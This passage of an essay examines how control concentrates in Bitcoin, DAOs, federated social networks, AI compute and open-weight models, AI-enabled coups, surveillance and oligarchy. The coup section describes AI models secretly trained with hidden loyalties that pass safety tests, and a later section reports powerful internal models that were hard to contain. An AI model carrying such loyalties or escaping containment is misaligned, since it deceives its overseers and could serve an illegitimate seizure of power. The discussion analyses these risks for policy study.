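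The miners own the machines, but the pool's operator usually decides which payments go into a block. An operator with more than half of the network's computing power could keep somebody's payments out of the ledger or reverse the pool's own recent payments, though it could not spend other people's bitcoins. In June 2014 the pool GHash.io reached about half. Many of its members left, and it promised to stay below 40 per cent. Leaving was easy because a miner can change pools by editing a line in the machine's settings.

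Miners have less control over Bitcoin's rules. In May 2017 a group of companies, including miners with more than 80 per cent of the network's computing power, agreed to double the block size limit. Many users and developers refused to run the new software, and the organisers gave up in November. If the miners had owned the nodes, the change would almost certainly have gone through.

Bitcoin also survived a ban in China, which had more of its miners than any other country. The government ordered them to stop in the spring of 2021, and the network's computing power fell by about half within weeks. Payments continued, though more slowly at first, and the computing power recovered by the end of the year as miners moved abroad, many to the United States. The Chinese government could have closed a single payments company much more easily. But the largest mining pool is now American, so American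 regulators may have more influence over Bitcoin than they used to.

### Votes in proportion to tokens

A decentralised autonomous organisation, or DAO, is a group that makes decisions by voting with tokens on a blockchain. A typical DAO runs a lending service. Anybody with enough tokens can propose, for example, to change the interest rate or spend some of the group's money. If the proposal passes, a program on the blockchain can carry it out without a manager's approval. Most DAOs count one vote per token, partly because they cannot tell whether a thousand accounts belong to a thousand people or to one, which is also why Bitcoin relies on computing power.

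Founders and early investors usually receive many of the tokens, and anybody can buy more. *Slaying the Dragon* reports an analysis of 342 DAOs in which voters who each had more than 5 per cent of the votes on a proposal held 76.2 per cent of the voting power between them. Another study, of 872 DAOs, found that in 7.5 per cent of DAOs the people who had built or run the organisation had enough votes on average to decide matters without other voters.

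Low turnout makes large holdings more powerful. Participation averaged about 6.3 per cent, compared with 70 to 80 per cent in ordinary companies. At Uniswap and Compound, two of the largest financial DAOs, holders used less than 10 per cent of the tokens in a typical vote. If holders use 10 per cent of all tokens in a vote, somebody who votes with just over 5 per cent of all tokens can outvote everybody else combined.

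In July 2024 a trader known as Humpy and his allies used their tokens to pass a proposal at Compound by about 682,000 votes to 634,000. It would have moved tokens worth about $24 million into a vault the group controlled. Other members called this an attack, although it followed the voting rules. Humpy dropped the plan within days, after negotiations about a new way to pay token holders. In April 2022 an attacker at Beanstalk, another financial DAO, borrowed enough money to gain a majority of the votes, voted to transfer the organisation's funds and repaid the loan, all within seconds. Beanstalk lost about $182 million.

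DAOs still do some things well. ConstitutionDAO raised more than $40 million from thousands of people within days to bid for a rare copy of the American constitution, and offered refunds when it lost the auction. Votes and payments on a blockchain are also public, so researchers can measure how concentrated power is in DAOs far more easily than in most private companies, and members can see who holds it, although seeing this does not give them more power.

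### Mastodon and Bluesky

Mastodon, which the German programmer Eugen Rochko released in 2016, looks much like Twitter but works more like email. Each server has its own owner and rules, and its members can follow people on other servers through a shared protocol called ActivityPub. Nobody can expel a server from the whole network. When Gab, a site popular with the far right, adopted Mastodon's software in 2019, Rochko could not stop it, but the owners of most other servers refused to connect to Gab. Each owner decides what that server's members can see, and members who dislike the decision can move to another server. They can take their followers with them if the old server allows it, but not their old posts.

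Mastodon has thousands of servers, but in 2025 roughly a third of its active users were on one, mastodon.social, which Rochko's own organisation runs. Newcomers often found the choice of servers confusing, so in May 2023 Mastodon's official app began to suggest mastodon.social by default. This made joining easier but increased the concentration the network was designed to avoid. Mastodon is still much less concentrated than an ordinary social network, where one company holds every account.

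Bluesky, which began as a project inside Twitter, uses one kind of server to store users' posts, another to collect posts from all over the network, and a third to assemble them into timelines. Users can in principle change any of these and keep their names, posts and followers, but a 2024 study by Leonhard Balduf and colleagues found that the Bluesky company stored the data of more than 99 per cent of accounts. Christine Lemmer-Webber, who helped to write ActivityPub, argued that year that Bluesky was not really decentralised, because collecting every post on the network takes far more storage than most volunteers can afford. But she credited it with making it possible for users to leave the company without starting again.

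In April 2025 Bluesky hid 72 accounts from users in Turkey at the government's request. It did this through its own app, and people there could still read at least some of the accounts through apps made by others. A community called Blacksky has also built its own versions of all the main parts of the system. But most people use the official app, so a government that can pressure the company can still limit what most users see.

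### Why control gathered again

Moxie Marlinspike, who created the encrypted messaging app Signal, gave two explanations in *My first impressions of web3* (2022) for why decentralised networks tend to become centralised. One is that people do not want to run their own servers, so companies that offer to do it for them succeed. The other is that a company can improve its own product quickly, while a protocol changes only when many independent organisations agree.

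Marlinspike tested some blockchain services by making an artwork and recording its ownership on Ethereum. The picture changed depending on where people viewed it. OpenSea, the main marketplace for such works, removed it after a few days, and it then disappeared from his digital wallet too. The blockchain still listed him as the owner, but the wallet was getting its list of his works from OpenSea. A phone cannot realistically store the whole blockchain, so nearly all apps relied on two companies, Infura and Alchemy, to read it for them, and the apps did not check whether the data they received was correct.

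Staltz disputed the first explanation in *Some people want to run their own servers*, and *Unpacking Moxie's "People don't want to run their own servers, and never will"* argued that home servers are hard for ordinary users but that "never" is too strong. More than a fifth of popular domains still run their own mail server, which supports the objection. But the proportion has halved in ten years, and these domains belong to organisations, many of which employ technical staff. It is hard to tell how much of the decline reflects what people want, because the large providers' spam filters also made it harder to run an independent mail server.

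The evidence for the second explanation is better. Marlinspike pointed out that WhatsApp encrypted everybody's messages within about a year, while most email remained readable by the companies carrying it. In 2023, Signal introduced encryption that should withstand future quantum computers. *They Will See Johnny's Message* (Park, Nam and colleagues, 2026) tested the servers that receive mail for about 508,000 domains and found that 33 per cent supported such encryption by September 2026. Of the domains that did, about 87 per cent had their mail run by Google, and fewer than 850 ran their own servers. Microsoft's servers did not support it.

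Even Google supported the new encryption only for incoming mail. Of the eight providers that Park and colleagues tested, only two used it for outgoing mail. A large provider can upgrade millions of mailboxes at once, but it cannot upgrade the whole email system alone.

Marlinspike proposes accepting central servers and using cryptography to limit what their owners can do. Signal works this way, so its staff cannot read users' messages. But they can still decide who may use the service, and users depend on Signal's suppliers. When part of Amazon's cloud service failed in October 2025, Signal stopped working for many people.

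Nottingham, who does not speak for the Internet Engineering Task Force, the internet's main standards body, argues that decentralising one part of a system often moves control to another, such as the writing of the software or the process for changing the rules. For example, when Ethereum stopped using mining in 2022, no single company ran the network, but a fairly small community of developers had to coordinate the change. This account fits Bitcoin's mining pools and Bluesky's app well. It is less useful for prediction, because it gives no way to tell which part control will move to, and a sceptic can nearly always find some part that is still centralised.

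Nathan Schneider, a media scholar at the University of Colorado Boulder, goes further in *Decentralization: An Incomplete Ambition* (2019). He thinks that in many cases "the center never departed", and that talk of decentralisation kept people from noticing where it was. One of his examples is Git, a tool that gives every programmer a full copy of a project's history. Most programmers came to use it through a single website, GitHub, which Microsoft bought in 2018 for $7.5 billion. Another is an early Ethereum investment fund called The DAO, from which a hacker took millions of dollars' worth of cryptocurrency in 2016. Vitalik Buterin, Ethereum's co-founder, had no formal power to reverse the theft, but most users followed his lead and adopted a new version of the ledger that undid it.

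Schneider concludes that "Decentralized technology does not guarantee decentralized outcomes" and that designers should expect some centres of power to form and make them accountable from the start. An elected board can be easier to challenge than a founder whom everybody trusts. The DAO case also shows the value of being able to leave, since the minority who objected kept the old ledger going as Ethereum Classic. However, it has always been worth far less than Ethereum, because most users and developers stayed with Ethereum.

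Tim Wu puts more of the blame on companies and governments. In *The Age of Extraction* (2025), he argues that platforms attracted users and sellers with good terms, made it hard for them to leave and then charged them more. He also argues that weak enforcement of competition law let the largest platforms buy potential rivals. Facebook, for example, bought Instagram in 2012 and WhatsApp in 2014.

The chat protocol XMPP gives Wu's argument some support. Like email, it lets people who use different services write to one another. Google's chat service worked this way from 2006, but in 2013 Google began replacing it with one that did not connect to outsiders. WhatsApp built its system on a version of XMPP and never opened it to other services. The protocol itself remained open, so the companies' decisions kept other services out. But Google said the old protocol was holding back new features,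 which also fits Marlinspike's explanation.

Wu's account explains Mastodon and Bitcoin less well. A non-profit organisation runs mastodon.social, and a third of users gathered there without any company buying its rivals. Bitcoin's pools grew although their members could leave at any time. Convenience and economies of scale seem enough to produce a few large providers, but business strategy and weak law may explain why some become so hard to leave. Even these providers are not always secure. In November 2025 an American judge ruled that the government had not proved that Facebook's owner, Meta, still held a monopoly, partly because people spend so much time on TikTok and YouTube.

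### Keeping systems open and making it easier to leave

Some open protocols have stayed open despite attempts to close them. Most podcasts use RSS, a format that lets any app collect new episodes from any publisher. From 2019 Spotify spent more than $1 billion on podcasting and made some of the most popular programmes exclusive to its app. It later gave up much of this strategy, and in 2024 Joe Rogan's programme, its most famous exclusive, returned to other services. Advertising pays for most podcasts, so their makers lose money when they give up listeners on other apps.

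Email is also still open in that a firm with its own domain can move from Google to another provider and keep its addresses. Somebody with a gmail.com address who switches has to tell every contact about the change. Both use the same protocol, but only the firm controls the domain in its addresses.

Laws can give other customers a similar advantage. American regulators had already made telephone companies connect their networks, but until 1993 a business that changed company lost its toll-free number, which it might have advertised for years. The economist Brian Viard found that AT&T's prices for toll-free contracts fell by about 14 per cent after businesses could keep their numbers. Customers who stayed with AT&T benefited too, because the company had to treat them better once they could leave without losing their numbers.

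In early 2024, as the European Union's Data Act came into force, Google, Amazon and Microsoft stopped charging cloud customers to move their data elsewhere. The Act bans all switching charges from January 2027. But a company that has built its software around Amazon's tools may still need months of work to move, which often costs more than the fee did.

The European Union's Digital Markets Act, whose main duties took effect in March 2024, has had mixed results so far. It requires Apple to show iPhone users a list of browsers instead of defaulting to its own, Safari. Most iPhone owners still use Safari, but Mozilla, which makes Firefox, said its daily iPhone users in Germany and France roughly doubled from a low level.

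The Act also requires WhatsApp to exchange messages with other services that ask. The first two, the little-known BirdyChat and Haiku, connected in November 2025. Signal and Threema, two better-known rivals, declined because they thought connecting would weaken their users' privacy. WhatsApp users also have to switch the feature on before they can receive messages from other services. Telephone subscribers in 1984 could receive calls from another company's customers without doing anything, which may be one reason the older rules had much larger effects.

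## Artificial intelligence

Only a few companies make the most capable AI models, mainly because of economies of scale, which are much stronger in making a model than in running one. Network effects matter much less than they did for the telephone, because a chatbot is about equally useful whether or not a user's friends have the same one. People lose very little when they switch chatbots, whereas people who leave WhatsApp lose touch with friends who stay.

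### What it costs to make and run a model

A language model's behaviour depends on its parameters, often hundreds of billions of numbers. Developers set them through training, in which a program predicts the next piece of text in an enormous collection, compares each prediction with the real text and adjusts the parameters slightly. Training can take months. Tens of thousands of chips have to exchange results constantly, so developers usually put them in a few data centres with very fast connections. After training, the parameters stay the same, and answering one user's question does not depend on answering another's. Many unconnected machines with different owners can therefore run copies of the same model.

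The specialised computing capacity for this work, or compute, comes from a supply chain dominated by a few companies. Stead and Hobbs report in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* that Nvidia had 83 per cent of the AI chip market by value in the first quarter of 2026. Amazon, Microsoft and Google control more than two-thirds of AI compute. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes about 90 per cent of the world's most advanced chips and relies on one Dutch firm, ASML, for the machines that print the finest patterns on chips. Governments can use these bottlenecks too, as the United States has done since 2022 by restricting exports of advanced chips to China. According to ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025*, a small number of companies and countries also control most of the skilled staff and data needed for the best models.

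Developers rarely publish what a training run costs. GPT-4, which OpenAI trained in 2022, reportedly cost more than $100 million. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier et al., 2024) found that the cost of the most expensive runs had been multiplying by about 2.4 each year. If that continued, a leading run in 2026 would cost roughly $3 billion, though this extrapolation could easily be wrong by a factor of two or three.

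Better methods make it cheaper to train a model of a given ability, but building the leading models is still expensive. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), the compute needed to reach the same performance falls about threefold a year, while the compute used in notable training runs has grown about 4.5-fold a year. If both trends lasted three more years, a newcomer could match today's best model with a twenty-seventh of the compute, but the leaders would be using about ninety times as much as they do now. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported spending only $5.6 million on the final training run of a 2024 model, but that figure excluded its earlier research and experiments.

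Running a finished model costs far less than training it. Suppose a developer spends $1 billion on training and then publishes the parameters. A hospital could run the model on a rented server with eight AI chips. At $3 per chip per hour, the server would cost $24 an hour, or about $210,000 a year. If it produces 2,000 tokens (pieces of words) a second across all its users, and a typical answer has 750 tokens, it can give 9,600 answers an hour at a quarter of a cent each.

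The developer has to recover the cost of training as well. If it wants to do so within a year, the cost of each answer depends heavily on how many it sells:

| Who provides the answer | Running cost | Share of training cost | Total per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer selling a billion answers a day | 0.25 cents | 0.27 cents | 0.52 cents |
| Developer selling a million answers a day | 0.25 cents | $2.74 | $2.74 |
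| Hospital running the published model | 0.25 cents | None | 0.25 cents |

The hospital gets the lowest figure only if it keeps the server busy day and night. If it used a tenth of the server's capacity, each answer would cost 2.5 cents, and it would probably save money by paying a large provider with enough customers to keep its servers busier. Larger operators therefore also have some advantage in running a model, but a hospital that prefers independence can afford to run its own.

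### Open-weight models and other alternatives

The hospital's position depends on somebody publishing an open-weight model worth running. Anybody can download, run and alter the trained parameters of such a model, and the developer cannot recall the copies or change the rules for people who already have them. DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, avoided questions on subjects that the Chinese government censors. Within a month the American company Perplexity had retrained it to answer them and published the altered version. The same underlying model gave different answers depending on who controlled it.

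The best open-weight models have been catching up with the best closed ones. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimated the gap at about a year in 2024 and about three months on average in late 2025. In late 2026 the leading open-weight models, most of them Chinese, were still some months behind the best models on sale and further behind the strongest models that American companies had built but not released.

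Getting the newest AI model a few months late may matter a great deal in security, though it hardly matters to a hospital that wants to summarise letters. Cotra (2026) argues in *Could a company overpower nations?* that people will increasingly need AI to protect themselves from AI, as police need cars to catch criminals in cars. If the newest model can find flaws in a bank's software that older models miss, the bank will want that model before a thief gets it.

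Open-weight models decentralise control over running and modifying AI much more than control over developing it. Few organisations can afford to train a model that competes with the best, and those that publish their models today can withhold the next version. *Counterweights and Complementarities* proposes that governments fund open models, which would add developers that do not need to make a profit. Swiss public universities released one such model, Apertus, in 2025, but it was much less capable than the leading commercial models.

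In October 2026 the Decentralization Research Center published *Alternatives to Concentrated AI*, a survey by Samuel Vance-Law and Kyle Bligen. They interviewed thirty-six people who build or study alternatives, and examined nearly thirty working systems, institutions and standards. They concluded that chip manufacturing and the largest training runs remain concentrated, but that working alternatives exist everywhere else and do not depend on matching the most advanced models. That fits the difference in costs between training a model and running one. However, people who build alternatives are likely to think well of them, and the builders themselves wrote the survey's three case studies. A system can also work without attracting many users, as Mastodon does, while ChatGPT has about 900 million users a week.

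### Chatbots and shared belief

The Argument's 2026 essay *Are you there Grok?* argues that AI helps people agree on basic facts, whereas many people expected it to flood the internet with fakes until nobody could. It starts with the thousands of people a day who ask Grok, the chatbot on X, whether a post is true. Social media made it easy for anybody to publish, but a handful of companies now produce the answers that hundreds of millions of people read. Researchers move between these companies, which train their models on overlapping data. Newspapers, academic publishers and Wikipedia make up a far larger share of that data than of the internet. Further training then steers the models towards mainstream expert opinion. The essay argues that when the models are wrong, they usually err in that direction too.

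AI summaries in search results could reduce the number of sources people see. The Argument cites a study from early 2026 in which AI summaries cut clicks to other websites by 38 per cent and raised the share of searches that ended without a click from 54 to 72 per cent. In a test by Kelsey Piper, one of its writers, two American models and a Chinese one gave broadly liberal answers to the same fifteen questions, even in languages whose speakers mostly hold other views. Fifteen questions are too few to establish much, but we would expect the American and Chinese models to agree if their developers trained them on similar text.

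In *How AI Will Reshape Public Opinion* (March 2026), the philosopher Dan Williams expects language models to return some influence to experts. According to the Ukrainian site Hvylya's summary, he argues that social media helped populists less by spreading fake news than by showing voters opinions that established newspapers and parties had kept out, and by making supporters easier to mobilise. Language Log's *AI ↔ Social Media?* (2026) quotes a similar argument from John Burn-Murdoch in the *Financial Times*, but also cites reports of "AI psychosis", in which conversations with a chatbot seem to strengthen a person's delusions.

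Experiments partly support Williams. Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand (2024) had people talk with a language model about a conspiracy theory they believed. Their belief fell by about 20 per cent on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. But the researchers had told the model to argue against the theory. Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) instructed 19 models to argue for assigned positions on 707 political issues, in conversations with nearly 77,000 people in Britain. The models changed opinions, and the methods that made them more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

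The main reply to the centralisation argument is that one model can serve people with opposing views. A socialist and a libertarian can use it to write opposing speeches, and a conspiracy theorist can ask it for the best case that the moon landings were fake. The Argument accepts this but compares it to printing, which produced books on every side while presses and licensing bodies remained gatekeepers. The comparison is useful because Luther's supporters could take a pamphlet to another printer, much as a dissatisfied user can switch to another chatbot. But a company can change how its chatbot answers everybody overnight, while a printer could not rewrite books it had already sold.

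xAI, the company behind Grok, tried this in July 2025. It told Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims and to treat the media as biased. Within days Grok was praising Hitler, and the company withdrew many of the changes. Later tests still placed Grok on the left overall, although the *New York Times* found that its answers on government and the economy had moved to the right. The episode suggests that owners can change a chatbot's answers quickly but may struggle to get the politics they want, because the training text continues to influence the results.

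The economist Lionel Page expects AI to weaken experts' influence rather than restore it. In *Power to the laypeople!* (2026), Page gives the example of Didier Raoult, a French scientist who promoted hydroxychloroquine as a treatment for Covid-19 and answered critics by pointing to his own credentials. Laypeople could use AI to check such claims. In *AI and democracy* (2026), Page suggests that citizens could also use AI agents to compare politicians' statements with the evidence and with what they said before. Page and Williams could both be right, because a patient might depend less on one doctor but more on a few models trained on what doctors publish. Individual experts would then lose authority, while expert consensus and the companies that own the models would gain it.

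### Rulers who need fewer people

Some researchers think AI could end rulers' dependence on other people's cooperation. Printing and radio changed who could speak to the public, but rulers still needed people to censor books, staff transmitters and arrest opponents. Those people could refuse, as the army in Bangladesh did in 2024. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, argue that even dictators rely on soldiers, civil servants and workers, which spreads power through society, but that sufficiently advanced AI could do those jobs and obey only one person.

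A simple calculation shows why numbers matter. Suppose a plot to seize power needs *n* people, and each has a chance *p* of exposing it. If they decide independently, the chance that nobody exposes it is

(1 − *p*)^*n*

If each person in a plot independently has a 1 per cent chance of exposing it, a plot of 500 people has a 0.7 per cent chance of staying secret, compared with 95 per cent for a plot of five. But people do not decide independently. Soldiers often wait to see which side others will join, and a few battalions have sometimes taken a country by persuading the rest not to intervene. Automation might therefore make more difference after a coup, when the new ruler has to survive strikes and disobedience.

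Davidson and colleagues describe other routes to a coup. The head of an AI company could secretly train models to serve the company's leaders, and those models could help build later ones with the same hidden loyalty. If the army then bought robots that ran on them, the robots might pass every safety test and still take part in a coup. Senior officials or executives could also keep the strongest models to themselves and use them to plan, persuade and break into computer systems. They recommend independent audits for secret loyalties, wider access to the best models, and several suppliers for critical government systems.

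Rose Hadshar's *Extreme power concentration*, published by 80,000 Hours, argues that AI could concentrate power, partly by replacing workers. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon employs about 1.5 million. Leaders of such organisations have to persuade their workers that the work is at least tolerable, but they would not have to if AI did most of it. Wealth would also move from workers to the owners of AI, and people might depend for advice on systems that favoured those owners. Each change could make the others easier. For example, a rich company could lobby against a law while its models advised both the officials and the voters considering it.

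*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose power to AI without a coup. Economies, states and cultures, it argues, have served human interests largely because they needed people to take part. As AI becomes better and cheaper at more tasks, firms and governments that keep using people will lose to those that do not, much as Dafoe's argument about competition predicts. A state that gets most of its revenue from taxes on AI profits has less reason to keep its citizens healthy, educated or content. Citizens could still vote, but companies would have the money and the motive to influence the result.

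Oil wealth partly tests what happens when a government depends less on its citizens. Michael Ross found in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001) that countries relying on oil tended to be less democratic, possibly because their governments did not need to tax people and so had less reason to listen to them. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011) followed countries over much longer periods and found that growing reliance on resources did not generally damage democracy. Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil and remained one, which suggests that good institutions can survive when a government depends less on its citizens for money. But Norway still needed human soldiers, police and officials, so its experience does not show what would happen if AI replaced them.

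### Estimates and objections

In November 2026 Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, published *Paths to extreme power concentration*, also posted by nonplus (2026). The post estimates a 23 per cent chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future, assuming that superintelligence arrives this century and reliably does what its controllers intend. Someone who thought there was a 50 per cent chance that both would happen would put the chance of this outcome, through the routes the post considers, at about 11 or 12 per cent. The numbers combine the author's gut estimates with a simple model that uses more gut estimates, and the ranges are wide.

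Presidents, prime ministers and dictators account for most of the estimated risk. In the two most likely scenarios, an autocracy pulls ahead of democratic countries in AI, or an elected leader allies with one of the top AI companies. The estimate for routes that depend on a company leader is lower, at about 8 per cent, because the company's government could notice and stop it. The limit of 25 people excludes less extreme outcomes, such as a ruling class of ten thousand people, even though almost everybody else would have lost power.

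One reason to doubt these scenarios is that the leading companies are closely matched. Cotra notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have stayed within a few months of each other, so none can easily dictate terms to the rest. But she worries that this could change if AI greatly speeds up AI research. A three-month lead means little when progress is slow, but if AI packed several years of progress into three months, the leader could have far stronger systems than anybody else.

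In *AI as Social Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi trace the argument's picture of the future to 1990s science fiction and deny that artificial general intelligence promises a "truly post-human bureaucracy". If they are right, a ruler who replaced clerks with AI would still need people, and at least some of them could refuse orders. Hadshar's case depends heavily on how completely AI replaces human labour. In one survey, leading AI researchers gave a 50 per cent chance that machines could do every task by 2047, but put the date for automating every occupation at 2116. The gap suggests that even specialists do not have a settled view.

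80,000 Hours lists further reasons why power might stay distributed. Almost everybody who has power now, including most politicians and billionaires, would lose it if one small group took control, so they have good reason to resist. Leaders may also hesitate to use AI for a coup if they fear it would turn on them. Developers can also train models to refuse to take part. In the constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, Anthropic asks them to refuse to help with illegitimate seizures of power, as soldiers and officials have sometimes refused. This safeguard depends on the training working, and whoever controls the training could remove it.

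Forecasts of ordinary authoritarianism are more modest. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that experts gave a 5 per cent chance that at least five of the ten largest economies would be authoritarian by 2040. Those who expected more states to be authoritarian argued that rapid progress in AI would improve tools for surveillance, censorship and repression.

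### What surveillance has done so far

Governments already use AI to do some of the work of police and informers. The best evidence on its effects comes from China. *AI-tocracy* (Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman, 2023) combined records of almost 3 million government contracts with reports of more than 9,000 episodes of unrest. After unrest in an area, its police bought more facial-recognition AI. Weather that made protest more likely led to less unrest in areas that had bought more of the technology.

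Comparing places by weather helps rule out that protests died down by themselves. It does not fully separate the effect of facial recognition from the effects of other changes, because governments that bought it also bought more cameras and may have policed protests more strictly. The data on unrest came from news reports, so they omit events that journalists missed or censors suppressed. The study also found that firms with police contracts went on to develop more software, including products for commercial customers. Repression and innovation may therefore have strengthened each other.

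In *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (2023), the same four economists found that autocracies and weak democracies were especially likely to import Chinese surveillance AI, and more so in years of domestic unrest. They found no such pattern in AI imports from the United States. The imports from China coincided with a decline in the quality of the buyers' institutions but may not have caused it, since a government that is already becoming more repressive would want such equipment anyway.

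An older Chinese surveillance programme offers more direct evidence on whether rulers come to need people less. Xu Xu (2021) found that counties with better digital surveillance arrested more political activists and spent less on public goods, possibly because officials who could identify likely opponents had less need to keep everyone else satisfied. This is close to what Kulveit and colleagues fear, and it happened with much simpler technology than today's AI.

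Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026), in *From Democracies to Autocracies*, compared six AI systems used under both kinds of government, including Flock Safety's number-plate readers in the United States, police facial-recognition vans in Britain and the Integrated Joint Operations Platform in China, which flags people in Xinjiang for investigation. They found, in both democracies and autocracies, many of the same features that enable repression, such as police access to data collected for other purposes and safety rules that users ignored. They had expected these features to differ considerably between political systems.

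Decentralised systems were not necessarily safer. Security agencies often ran centralised systems without formal oversight, but decentralised systems divided responsibility among so many police forces, companies and officials that nobody was clearly accountable. The researchers chose systems that already had a role in surveillance or control, so the study shows how such systems can enable abuse but not how often they do.

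The fate of two of the six systems suggests that institutions still make a large difference. Amsterdam tested Smart Check, which was meant to flag welfare applications for investigation, and dropped it in 2023 when a pilot showed that it was still biased. In Moscow, police have used Sfera, a facial-recognition system in the metro, to detain people who had protested, and those people had little chance of getting the system switched off.

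### Disputes over control in 2026

American companies, courts and voters spent much of 2026 arguing over who should make the rules for AI. Stead and Hobbs call a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon a "warning shot". Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the government refused to accept any restrictions. The Pentagon then designated the company a supply-chain risk. A federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one on 25 September, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (October 2026).

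The appeals court's majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk. In August, a California court had ruled that a parallel designation under another law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. The appeals ruling still stood in mid-November, as the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reported in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*.

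Both sides had an argument about concentrated power. An elected government can reasonably object to a private company deciding what the army may do. But if the government can punish a supplier for setting limits, fewer suppliers will set them. A company's refusal could also matter more as AI replaces soldiers who might have refused orders. If governments buy from several AI companies, as recommended, a secret loyalty in one company's models becomes less dangerous, but officials can also replace a company that refuses.

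The government was less demanding about the companies' conduct. On 29 September, executives of the largest AI companies and President Trump signed a "morally binding" commitment at the White House. Görgen (2026) points out in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* that the commitment leaves audits to the companies' boards and gives no public authority the power to receive reports or impose penalties.

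Staff at Anthropic and OpenAI were debating who should have the strongest models, including whether to keep future ones for internal use only. Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (November 2026) that both companies held models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some staff thought the problems could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. OpenAI said that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back.

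Keeping a dangerous model internal would stop criminals from using it, but would also give a few executives and researchers abilities that nobody else had, which is the exclusive access that Davidson and colleagues warn about. Publishing the model's parameters would avoid that problem but would let anybody remove its safeguards. Alternatively, a company could give access to outside auditors, security agencies or legislators, as 80,000 Hours suggests for models too dangerous to share widely. Somebody would still have to choose who got access, and in 2026 the companies largely made that choice themselves.

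Voters had more influence over data centres. On 3 November Americans in ten states voted on 41 local measures about them, by CNBC's count, and sided against the industry in nearly all. The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota, according to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (November 2026). Opponents complained mainly about electricity and water bills, water use and air pollution, so the results are little evidence of what voters thought of chatbots or concentrated power.

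A town can refuse a data centre, but it cannot decide what the company's models will do, and the company can usually build somewhere else. If enough towns refuse, compute will become scarcer, which could slow the leading companies but also protect those that already own data centres from new competitors. Towns may gain more by allowing construction with conditions. In 1890, Muncie used its control over telephone poles to get free service for its schoolhouses, and a town today could ask for cheaper electricity or for computing time for its university.

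## The case that human nature is the larger factor

People who think that human nature matters more than technology point to resemblances like the one between Muncie's bargain over telephone poles and today's disputes over data centres. In its strongest form, their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Most people share certain motives. They like to get their own way, copy one another, defer to people who seem to be in charge, and usually choose whatever takes the least effort. A minority want power badly enough to spend their lives pursuing it.
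2. These motives are much older than printing, and no invention has removed them.
3. A new technology gives everybody new opportunities, but people who already have money, office or followers can usually make the most of them. They can also influence which technologies get built.
4. Most other people go along with the result, because resisting is tiresome and everybody else seems to be going along too.
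5. Control therefore tends to gather in a few hands again, whatever the technology and whoever controlled it first.

According to this argument, a few ambitious people are enough to concentrate power if most others find it easier to follow than to object. Technology can still affect how quickly power concentrates and who ends up with it. Hardly anybody disputes that these motives exist, so the argument depends on whether they cause power to concentrate.

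### Leaders and members

Robert Michels, a German sociologist and disillusioned socialist, thought a few people end up running every large organisation. He studied socialist parties and trade unions because they believed in equality, and he reasoned that if even they came under the control of a small group of leaders, less idealistic organisations could hardly avoid it.

In *Oligarchy*, an extract from his 1911 book *Political Parties*, Michels describes a process that starts with an organisation's size. Ten thousand members cannot all meet in one place and settle every dispute, so they choose delegates. At first, members often watched their delegates closely. Italian farm workers required a four-fifths majority to elect the chief of their league, and their representative needed a document signed by every member before negotiating with employers. Many early English unions chose delegates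 in rotation or by lot.

These methods fell out of use as the work became more complicated, because unions needed officials who knew the law and could speak well in public. In 1906 the German socialists opened a school in Berlin to train them. Of its 141 students in 1910–11, 101 already worked for the movement or found jobs in it straight afterwards, and the other 40 went back to manual work. Ordinary members could no longer follow all the business and had to rely on summary reports. Delegates who had held office for a while came to think they had a right to it. Michels concluded that "Organization implies the tendency to oligarchy", a claim now known as the iron law of oligarchy.

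Michels's account supports the argument from human nature only in part, because much of the tendency towards oligarchy that he described has little to do with ambition. He called it a matter of technical necessity, and a large, complex party would need officials who knew more than its members even if everyone in it had good motives. Elsewhere he also cited motives, such as members' gratitude to their leaders and their relief that somebody else was doing the work.

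The best-known exception to the law is the International Typographical Union, a North American printers' union described in *Union Democracy* (1956) by Seymour Martin Lipset, Martin Trow and James Coleman. Two parties within the union competed for decades, and sitting officers often lost elections. Printers spent much of their free time together in clubs that the leaders did not control, which made it easier to organise an opposition. The union's officers presumably enjoyed their posts as much as other officers did, but rivals could remove them.

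Thomas Diefenbach divides Michels's reasoning into six arguments and rejects the idea that they amount to an iron law, according to a summary of his paper by TSElosophers (2020), a reading group at the University of Turku in Finland. In *Plebeian cooperativism*, Christiaens similarly argues that people who cite Michels against worker-owned firms misread him and misrepresent the research on how such firms work. One union is enough to show that the law is not iron, but there could still be a strong tendency, and measuring it takes many organisations.

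Shaw and Hill (2014), in *Laboratories of Oligarchy?*, looked for the tendency in 683 of the largest wikis on Wikia, a company that hosted websites written by volunteers, using records of every edit from 2004 to April 2010. Each wiki had administrators, volunteers with extra powers such as deleting pages and blocking users. If Michels was right, a growing wiki should become less likely to appoint new administrators, and its existing administrators should do more of the administrative work and undo more edits by experienced contributors. Shaw and Hill took an increase in these undone edits as a sign that the leaders' interests had diverged from the members'.

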